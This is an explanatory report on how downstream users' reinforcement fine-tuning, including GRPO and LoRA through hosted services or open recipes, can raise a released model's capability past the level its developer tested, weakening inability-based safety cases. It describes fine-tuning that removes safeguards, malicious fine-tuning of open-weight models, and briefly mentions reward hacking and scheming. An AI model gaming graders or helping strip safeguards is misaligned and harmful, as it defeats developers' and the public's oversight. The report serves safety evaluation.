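# Reinforcement fine-tuning by downstream users, and what it means for claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities

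## Why training after release matters for inability claims

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a finished AI language model on a chosen set of tasks. The model attempts the tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a reference answer or a second model acting as judge. Since late 2024, downstream users (anyone who adapts a released model other than its developer) have been able to do this with graders they write themselves, either through a hosted service or by running published training recipes on a model they have downloaded.

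Developers often defend a release with an inability claim, which is an argument that the model cannot do a specified dangerous thing, such as help an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid. The evidence comes from tests the developer runs on the model before release. A downstream user who trains the model further ends up with a different model, which the developer has usually never seen. Whether the claim still holds for that model depends on how much capability the training added and how large a safety margin the developer left.

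### The parts of an inability claim

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines what one might look like for an AI model and cyberattacks. It defines inability as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A control argument relies on filters and monitoring to stop a model that might otherwise do X, while a trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well even though it could do X. An inability claim depends on neither safeguards nor good behaviour, so it should still hold if a user removes every safeguard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) says it should hold even for a model whose weights anyone can download.

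The usual form of the claim has four parts, and the cyber template supplies an example of each.

1. A threshold. The evaluator starts from a way the model could do harm. In the template, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The threshold is the point at which the model's help would lift that person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
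2. A test. Nobody can try out the real attack, so the evaluator substitutes proxy tasks, safe exercises chosen so that failing them implies failing at the real thing. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The solver either finds it or doesn't, which makes scoring easy.
3. A score below the threshold, with evidence that the evaluator tried hard to get a higher one. This effort is elicitation. It includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning on relevant data. After weak elicitation, a low score is poor evidence of inability.
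4. A margin, meaning the distance between the score and the threshold. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model manages only an easy version, the difference in difficulty between that and a real attack is the margin.

The margin is there because other people may get more out of the model than the evaluator did. Goemans and colleagues concede that a state might have a private database of software vulnerabilities, and so better training data than any evaluator. To allow for this, they suggest setting the threshold conservatively. Clymer and colleagues make the same point with GPT-2, an early and very weak model. They write that GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that it is hard to rule out that later modifications would make it dangerous, so a developer has to show a large margin.

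Let *s* be the measured score, *T* the threshold, and *g* the largest gain that a user's later training could produce on the same tasks. The claim is true of the released model if *s* < *T*. It is true of everything that users can turn the model into only if *s* + *g* < *T*, which means that *g* must be smaller than the margin *T* − *s*. This is a simplification, since on most test scales gains don't simply add up. An evaluator can measure *s* directly, but must either estimate *g* or attempt the training.

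Company policies have started to include safety margins. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the Chinese developer's December 2026 framework, which bars it from publishing the weights of a model in its top risk tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines. Policies can be vague about what the margin is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to adjust the "alert threshold" of its tests if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The reviewers thought the buffer was probably an allowance for gains made after the test. They scored the policy at 25% on this point and wanted the allowance stated explicitly.

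### A sound test that stops applying

Suppose a kennel wants to assure buyers that a dog can't open a garden gate. The staff shut the dog behind a latched gate, put food on the other side, and watch for an hour on each of several days. The dog never gets through. This is a good test. The buyer then takes the dog home and, over two weeks, teaches it to open gates by giving it a treat first for touching the latch with its nose, then only for lifting the latch a little, and finally only for opening the gate.

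The staff correctly observed what the dog could do that week, but the buyer needed to know what it could learn to do later. Nobody showed the dog how to lift a latch with its nose. The buyer only had to recognise progress and reward it, which is what a grader does in reinforcement fine-tuning.

Clymer and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their standard inability argument includes a step claiming that the model will still fail the proxy tasks as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. One of their examples is someone training a published model on data that brings out new capabilities. They say a developer can support this step either by continuing to test after release, which requires keeping the weights secure, or by forecasting the model's capabilities and showing a comfortable margin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists how to treat enhancements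 after deployment among the open questions for inability arguments.

The same weakness appears when developers change their own models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers point out that developers update models continuously between major releases, and that results for one version don't carry over to the next unless someone tracks the changes. Training by a downstream user also creates a new version, and the developer may have no record of it.

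### How a model acquires its abilities

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns their patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge.

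Post-training makes a base model useful by teaching it to follow instructions, reason through problems at length, and decline harmful requests. It needs much less computing power than the initial training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Downstream users can now repeat part of post-training themselves on a smaller scale, which gives them access to one of the sources of developers' recent gains.

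Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Somebody has to write these answers, collect them from a stronger model or search for good solutions, and the result depends heavily on what the examples contain. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that if no example shows the wanted behaviour, SFT gives the model no signal for discovering it.

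Reinforcement learning does not require example answers. The model produces its own, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely and the rest less likely. Some rewards reflect human preferences, while verifiable rewards come from an automatic check of the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum matches the known result. The method works only if the model produces something worth rewarding. Developers also commonly keep the model close to its starting point. Li and Liu argue that training then mainly increases how often the model gives good answers it could already produce. This can cause a large jump in a test score.

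### What later training changes

The simplest thing a downstream user can do is train the model to stop refusing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and they count thousands of text models that people have modified to remove them. This weakens an argument that rests on refusals. It doesn't affect an inability claim that the developer tested on a helpful-only variant, a version that doesn't refuse, because the result never depended on refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar distinction, in which an inability argument requires that the model lack the dangerous capability even without its safety measures, while reliable refusal supports a control or trustworthiness argument.

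*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a test by Thinking Machines, which publishes a model named Inkling and runs a training service. The company fine-tuned variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The variants gave no help beyond what existing downloadable models already provide. This is decent evidence that refusals were not hiding some large capability. But the training aimed at compliance, so the test doesn't show how capable Inkling could become if a user trained it to get better at finding software vulnerabilities.

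Fine-tuning after release can bring out an ability the model already had or add one it lacked. If the model can do a task but refuses to, training only needs to remove the refusals. If it succeeds only occasionally, say once in fifty tries, rewarding those successes will make it more reliable. If it lacks the ability entirely, it must first learn more basic steps.

Both effects raise the score towards the threshold, so both bear on an inability claim, and once the score crosses the threshold it makes no practical difference which was responsible. However, they differ in the resources they require. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical when a model is tested simply by asking it to do the task. Bringing out a latent ability may take so little data and computing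 power that people with few resources could do it. Teaching an absent one requires getting more information into the model, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. Their case rests on definitions, proofs and toy models, so it explains why the requirements should differ but doesn't estimate them for a current system.

Whether a user's training draws out latent ability or adds new ability also affects what an evaluator could have caught before release. Thorough elicitation can find latent ability, so if a user finds it later, the test fell short. Elicitation can't find ability that the user has yet to add, so the evaluator can cover it only by leaving a safety margin or doing a trial run of the training. Li and Liu argue that supervised and reinforcement training can each draw out latent ability or add new ability. They separate the two by what the model can practically produce within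 a limited budget of attempts and training.

Evaluators have long used fine-tuning in their tests, but mostly supervised fine-tuning. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues called it the gold standard for showing inability. They considered reinforcement learning an ideal addition, but gave its failure less weight because it rewards whatever the model happens to try and doesn't directly encourage intelligent exploration. That view is sensible about what a failed training run proves, but less reassuring when a user's run succeeds. They also noted that supervised fine-tuning can miss a capability because the model may be able to do the task with a different strategy from the one in the human examples. A grader that checks only the outcome will reward that strategy as readily as any other.

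### Who can train what

What a downstream user can do with a model depends on the access the developer gives. A user who can only send requests to a hosted closed model and receive answers can write clever prompts and build software around the model, but cannot train it. The developer can also filter requests, close accounts and replace the model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an April update of GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering.

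A hosted training service goes further by letting users change the model's behaviour with their own data and, on a service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, their own training loops. The weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines ranks the potential for misuse above that of requests alone but below that of published weights, because the provider can still monitor use, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. The company has a commercial interest in that ranking, though its reasoning seems sound. It doesn't establish how well the controls work, however, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of fine-tuning services can override the safety guardrails of hosted models too.

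These controls disappear with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can train it against any grader, on hardware the developer never sees, and can switch off any filter that came with it. The developer also cannot recall it. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o withdrawal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month from a single site. The developer of such a model can hardly rely on control. It can argue that the release adds little to what other downloadable models already offer, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, or that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

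Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced downstream user could extract from it through fine-tuning, and would treat it as crossing a given danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed model. The average user's lack of skill is no protection, because one professional team can do the training and upload the result for everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment for open-weight models. DeepSeek's policy, as TechNode reports it, requires tests of open-weight candidates without the safeguards of the company's own service. Those tests reproduce how downstream users would run the model but don't cover what they might do by retraining it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company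 trained its own model as an attacker might and concluded that it still fell short of the danger threshold.

So we need to know how far reinforcement fine-tuning, with the data, money and skill that downstream users have, can raise a model's score above the one its developer measured, and whether developers' published assessments allow for a gain of that size.

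## How a user's grader changes the model

To train a model by reinforcement, a user supplies a set of prompts and a grader. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a hosted service the company is winding down, gives a harmless example. A fictional company, Copernicus, wants a model that answers questions about its security in line with its written policy. The prompts are questions such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. Each answer must contain a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. The user also attaches a reference answer to each prompt, which only the grader uses, so the model never trains on its text.

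### One training step

1. The service takes a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. The model attempts each prompt several times. One complete attempt, including the reasoning and any use of tools, is a rollout. The model picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. The grader turns each rollout into a number, the reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. A rollout that beat the group's average gets a positive advantage, and one that fell short gets a negative advantage.
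5. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The next step starts from the changed model.
6. At intervals, the service runs the model on a validation set, made up of prompts that it doesn't train on, and records the average reward.

OpenAI's guide includes a sample log from step 10 of a 20-step job. The step took 12 minutes, and the model produced about 500 rollouts, with an average of 3,330 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning in each. The average reward was 0.42 on that step's training prompts and 0.68 on the validation set. The validation average is the better guide to progress, because each step uses different training prompts, which makes the training average fluctuate. Even the validation average only measures success with the grader, which a model can sometimes achieve without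 doing the task properly (reward hacking).

### What a grader can be

OpenAI's *Graders* describes several types, most of which return a score between 0 and 1.

- A string check compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It suits answers such as a city's name or a yes or no.
- A text similarity grader measures how close the wording is to a reference answer, which allows for a misspelt name.
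- A code grader is a program that the user writes. It can do any calculation on the answer, within limits on time and memory.
- A judging model reads the answer and scores it according to written instructions.
- A multigrader combines the scores of other graders with a formula.

The Copernicus example uses a multigrader. A string check compares the verdict with the reference, a judging model scores the explanation, and each counts for half. The judge's instructions contain the whole security policy, a five-point scale and some scored examples. For example, if the question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit, the right verdict is "needs review", because the policy doesn't mention encryption in transit. A model that answers "yes" and explains that the company encrypts data both in transit and at rest gets 0 for the verdict and, under the judge's instructions, 0.5 for a partly right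 explanation. The total reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

OpenAI recommends giving partial credit through a smooth score, which rises gradually as answers improve, over a pass/fail mark because it provides more training signal. If all the rollouts are wrong but some are less wrong than others, a smooth grader can still rank them.

For some tasks, recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one. A program can quickly check whether a string of characters opens a lock, even if the program's author doesn't know how to find a string that does.

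### From rewards to new weights

*DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper from DeepSeek, introduced a widely used method for comparing rollouts and updating the model, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) samples a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Rollout *i* gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

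Suppose there are 8 rollouts and the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 2 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones.

GRPO then changes the weights to increase this objective:

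$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}]\Big\}\right]$$

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts and their groups of rollouts.
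- $q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ is rollout *i*, and $L_i$ is its length in tokens. $o_{i,t}$ is its token number *t*, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to a token, and $\pi_{old}$ is the probability that the model gave to it when it produced the rollouts. Their ratio $r_{i,t}$ measures how far training has already moved that token.
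- $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same one if the grader scores only the finished answer.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the limits of the clip, which replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range.
- $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from those of a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually the starting model. $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this drift.

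Most of this is there to keep training stable. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, so the update raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to the advantage. The clip matters if the algorithm reuses the same rollouts for several updates. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, if a token in a good rollout started at a probability of 10%, that rollout stops raising its probability once it passes 12%.

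Because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, training reinforces bad steps if the rollout still reaches the right answer. Over many rollouts this should mostly average out, since bad steps lead to wrong answers more often than good ones do. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, and OpenAI advises users to make answers hard to guess, for instance by replacing multiple choice with open-ended questions.

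The KL penalty is optional. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* warns that without it a model can lose general abilities, repeat itself or exploit flaws in the grader, and suggests starting with a moderate penalty. But the company's training service applies no penalty by default, so an evaluator can't count on it to keep a user's model close to the one the developer tested.

### Why the model must sometimes succeed

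If all 8 rollouts get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage is 0/0, which is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to 0. The rewards for that prompt then have no effect on the weights, whether the model got everything right or everything wrong.

This is why reinforcement needs some initial success. If the model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its rollouts, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^G$. For a group of 8, that chance is 7.7% when the success rate is 1%. When the success rate is 0.01%, the chance is 0.08%, or about one group in 1,250.

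The last column of the table below uses a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). Some versions of GRPO keep sampling a prompt until they have at least one success and one failure, and this takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts | Chance of a success in 64 rollouts | Average attempts to get both a success and a failure |
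|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.64% | 10,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

This effect appears in a training log from Thinking Machines' tutorial *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, in which a small model trains on school mathematics problems, with 16 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. At the first step, 9 of the 128 rollouts (7%) were correct. Every rollout was wrong in 9 of the 16 groups (56%), so the program skipped those groups and the model learned nothing from them. The formula predicts the same share, since 0.93 to the power of 8 is 0.56. The run stops after ten steps, with the success rate at 7.8%, and is too short to show much learning.

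OpenAI says that if a model has a 0% success rate, "you cannot bootstrap to higher performance levels through RFT". Developers choose their own training problems with this in mind. For its M1 model, the Chinese company MiniMax had a strong reasoning model try each mathematics problem ten times and kept only those with a pass rate above 0 and below 0.9 (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025).

OpenAI's advice offers only limited reassurance. If a model's true success rate on a task is zero, it can't learn from pass/fail rewards on that task, but a measured score of zero is much weaker evidence that learning is impossible. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task 1% of the time. An evaluator who gives it ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing all ten fail. A user with 300 similar prompts and 8 rollouts for each would still get at least one success on about 23 of the prompts in a single pass through the data.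 To be 95% confident that the rate is below even 0.1%, the evaluator would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row.

The condition also applies to the rewards on the user's training prompts, which needn't resemble the evaluator's test. A smooth grader can score some failures higher than others, and practice on problems the model can sometimes solve may carry over to ones it can't. Users can also try to raise the success rate first with hints, easier problems or some supervised training. Without such help, the model finds solutions mostly by luck. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, call this "largely blind exploration" because a reward for the final answer gives the model little guidance on how to reach it.

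GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when almost every rollout fails. One success in a group of 8 gets an advantage of +2.65, and one in a group of 64 gets +7.94. Thinking Machines leaves out the division, arguing that it gives very easy and very hard problems too much influence. Without it, the correct rollouts in the earlier example get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and a lone success in 64 gets +0.98. With either method, a rare success is weighted far more heavily than any single failure.

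### What supervised fine-tuning does instead

SFT starts from an example answer *y* and lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Lowering the SFT loss makes each token of the example more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT uses no reward and doesn't compare answers within a group. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO in a common form, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers each token's log-probability. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in GRPO it depends on the advantage, so it can be large, small or negative. SFT therefore only trains the model towards the answers in its data, while GRPO also trains it away from its own mistakes.

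The more important difference for an inability claim is that SFT can start from a success rate of zero. Training on a correct solution that somebody has written makes the model more likely to produce it, however unlikely it was before. A user with worked examples of a task can therefore make progress where a user with only a grader would be stuck, and a user with both can train on the examples first and then use the grader.

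Reinforcement fine-tuning also generates new training data as the model improves. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of this on a small model (1.3 billion parameters), comparing two methods that trained on the model's own answers after filtering them for correctness. One method collected answers only once, from the starting model, while the other kept collecting them from the model as it improved. The two performed about equally at first, but the method with fresh answers was clearly ahead later in training. This makes sense because an improving model produces solutions that the starting model would rarely have found.

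### Other algorithms, and LoRA

GRPO is a simplification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses the same clip. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward, and bases the advantage on how the actual reward compares with the prediction. GRPO replaces the second model's prediction with the average reward of the rollouts in a group, which saves a great deal of memory and computation.

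MiniMax's CISPO changes GRPO's clip. The company found that the clip was cutting out words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which are rare in the starting model's output but often mark the point where it reconsiders a line of reasoning. Their probabilities rose so fast after one update that the clip excluded them from later updates on the same rollouts. CISPO limits each token's weight without dropping any tokens. In the company's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in half as many training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the company's continued use of CISPO.

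A downstream user hardly has to understand any of this. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* shows that switching between PPO and CISPO on Tinker means changing one word in a line of code. The choice affects how fast and how stably a model learns, but it can't make up for a grader that gives every attempt the same score.

Users often don't retrain all of a model's weights either. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, an adapter. For each large grid of weights *W*, the model uses

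$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192. The hardware needs much less memory to train an adapter, and a service can keep one copy of the model and load many customers' adapters alongside it.

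Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, small adapters did as well as full training, even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little information a reward carries, perhaps one bit per rollout. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, or at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them. The experiments used only mathematics and fairly small models, and the company sells LoRA training, so it would be good to see the same comparison on long tasks with tools. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that a user limited to adapters will get smaller gains than one who can retrain the whole model.

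## Hosted services and open recipes, and what providers check

Training a model requires access to its weights, so the developer of a closed model decides whether outsiders can train it. OpenAI first let some customers fine-tune its models with reinforcement learning in December 2024, but has since nearly stopped allowing it. Other companies have built training services around open-weight models, and these services give customers much more freedom than OpenAI did.

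### OpenAI's service, from launch to wind-down

OpenAI first offered reinforcement fine-tuning through a research programme, announced on the second day of a twelve-day series of product announcements. It recommended the method for tasks where accuracy matters and where a grader can easily compare the answer with a correct one. Outsiders had to apply, and TMTPost's *OpenAI Launches Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program on Day Two of Presentation Series* (2024) reported that the company wanted applications from research institutions, universities and businesses. According to *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, participants had to bring training data, separate validation data and a grader definition. OpenAI showcased the method on o1-mini, a small reasoning model. Interconnects predicted that the programme would bring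 reinforcement learning "to the masses". The method did spread, but most users now have to get it from somewhere other than OpenAI.

OpenAI then opened the paid service to "verified organizations" in May 2025, announcing the change in a forum post, *Fine-tuning updates*. Customers could fine-tune an OpenAI reasoning model for the first time, but only o4-mini, another small model. They uploaded prompts and a grader, but OpenAI kept most of the control because it ran the training and hosted the finished model on its servers.

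The grader also had to run on OpenAI's own systems. When a user asked to connect scoring models they already had on another company's cloud, an OpenAI employee replied that the service didn't yet support external graders. A grader confined to those systems can't test the model's answer on another machine and report the result, which rules out rewards for many practical tasks.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud platform, now called Foundry, and built its own reinforcement fine-tuning service there. In *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), Microsoft promised reinforcement training of o4-mini in the same month as OpenAI's launch. By May 2026 it listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview, with a warning that some customers might not have access. It was also previewing graders that call a program on an outside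 server, which removes the restriction OpenAI's user had run into.

The GPT-5 preview gets one line in a table of supported models, but it deserves more attention because it let some outside customers use reinforcement training on a much stronger model than o4-mini. Microsoft's guide doesn't give the number of customers or explain how Microsoft chose them.

OpenAI then began closing its own service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the base models.

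Reinforcement fine-tuning ended sooner. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed o4-mini and all its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By mid-November the model was no longer on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns, as one would expect if the shutdown went ahead. OpenAI supports reinforcement fine-tuning on no other model, so the January date matters only to customers doing other kinds of fine-tuning. Even they gain little from it, because OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January, and a customer who trains one of them on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result.

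The company gave commercial reasons. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster than training. These reasons plausibly explain why a business might stop fine-tuning a model to write in its house style, but they don't show that reinforcement training is unnecessary for difficult tasks. Sawers also cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, who thinks a small elite of firms such as Cursor and Cognition is training more than ever. These firms run continuous reinforcement learning with their own staff and hardware.

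OpenAI has closed *self-serve* training, but it could still train models for outsiders under private arrangements, as it has before. Its Pioneers program offered companies building products in selected industries individual help from OpenAI researchers, and advertised fine-tuning of reasoning models as a benefit. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from the wind-down that no outsider can have a newer OpenAI model trained.

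### What still runs on closed models

Three weeks before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft (2026) expanded its service by letting customers train o4-mini from 13 regions of its cloud, at lower rates, and adding three newer models as judges. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the ordinary o4-mini on 16 October 2026, but to let existing customers continue training it until at least 16 April 2027 and to keep their trained versions running until 16 October 2027. Existing customers can therefore still train a model on Microsoft's platform after OpenAI has withdrawn it from its own. Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuned models didn't mention GPT-5. Microsoft was still developing the platform in November 2026, when *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) listed training among the areas with updates.

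Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a service close to OpenAI's original design. AWS announced it in *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* with support for one model, Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, and said it would add more. The customer writes a reward function in Python or instructions for a judging model, and can start from one of seven templates. The service can train on the customer's stored requests to Amazon's models. AWS runs the training loop and hosts the trained model. It aims the product at "everyday developers" without deep expertise in machine learning.

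Sawers notes that business customers can also fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms. This refers to fine-tuning in general, which may not include training against a customer's own grader.

### Services for open-weight models

Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 with a waiting list. On 12 December 2025, the company ended the waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, built for long reasoning and tool use. From then on, anyone who signed up could apply reinforcement learning to one of the largest downloadable models.

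Tinker's customers write the training loop themselves and choose the data, the rewards and the order of events. The service gives their code four functions: one generates text, one computes how the weights should change, one applies the change, and one saves the state of the training. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service started with 14 text-only models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It has since added more than 20 others, including models from DeepSeek, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the company's own Inkling. They range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

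Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a service in which the customer's script requests a response from the company's machines, carries out any actions in the customer's own sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), scores the result and sends back the training signal. Customers can train an adapter or, for some models, every weight, then download the finished model and run it anywhere. Baseten sells a similar product for models of more than 2 trillion parameters. Nebius' *Reinforcement fine-tuning research program* describes a program that copied OpenAI's early approach. It required applications, limited places and offered help from Nebius' experts, ahead of a public release that Nebius planned for early 2026.

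| Service | Models for reinforcement training | Who writes the training loop | Where the trained model is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, with shutdown scheduled for 23 October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's servers |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini (existing customers only after 16 October 2026); GPT-5 in private preview as of May 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft's servers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite at launch | AWS | AWS's servers |
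| Tinker | Open-weight models, 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters | The customer | Thinking Machines' servers store the checkpoints (saved versions) |
| Together AI | Open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi | The customer | Together AI's servers, or anywhere after download |

Writing the training loop helps someone teach a model a hard task. On OpenAI's service, the customer chose only the prompts, the grader and a few settings. A customer who controls the loop can mix supervised training with rewards and introduce harder problems as the model improves. The loop can also include tasks in which the model takes dozens of actions with tools before it gets a score.

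### Recipes and libraries that anyone can run

Anyone with suitable hardware can do the same training without a hosted service by following public recipes. In November 2024, two weeks before OpenAI announced its programme, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released Tülu 3 with its training data and code. The institute also gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, and explained how it had trained the model. One variant, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length by reinforcement learning alone, without first training on worked examples. DeepSeek didn't release its training data, but its explanation was detailed enough for other developers to imitate the approach.

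Teaching slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, compare five later or well-known recipes. Four of them (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Nemotron 3) include a reinforcement stage. DeepSeek-R1 alternates between supervised and reinforcement training, doing each twice, while Nemotron 3 does all its supervised training first. The slides class OLMo 3 and Nemotron 3 as fully open, so a downstream user can study the whole training procedure as well as the finished model. One version of OLMo 3 omits the supervised stage, as R1-Zero did.

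A team that knows the recipe still needs the infrastructure to run it. PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used software for training neural networks, describes reinforcement training of large models as "a distributed systems problem". One group of machines has to produce rollouts quickly while another updates the weights, the two copies of the model have to stay synchronized, and long runs have to survive hardware failures. In 2024 a small team would have had to build much of this itself.

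Free libraries now handle reinforcement fine-tuning. Miles, from RadixArk, runs the whole cycle and copies the new weights back to the machines that generate the next batch. In the version that LMSYS (2026) describes, each agent rollout gets its own isolated environment, which carries out the model's actions and returns the reward. Another library, slime, has a longer record. According to the cloud company ThakiCloud, it was used to train versions 4.5 to 5.2 of GLM, one of the leading Chinese open-weight model families, and it also works with Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models. In 2025, PyTorch released torchforge, an experimental library meant to let researchers write a reinforcement learning algorithm almost as briefly as they would sketch it on paper.

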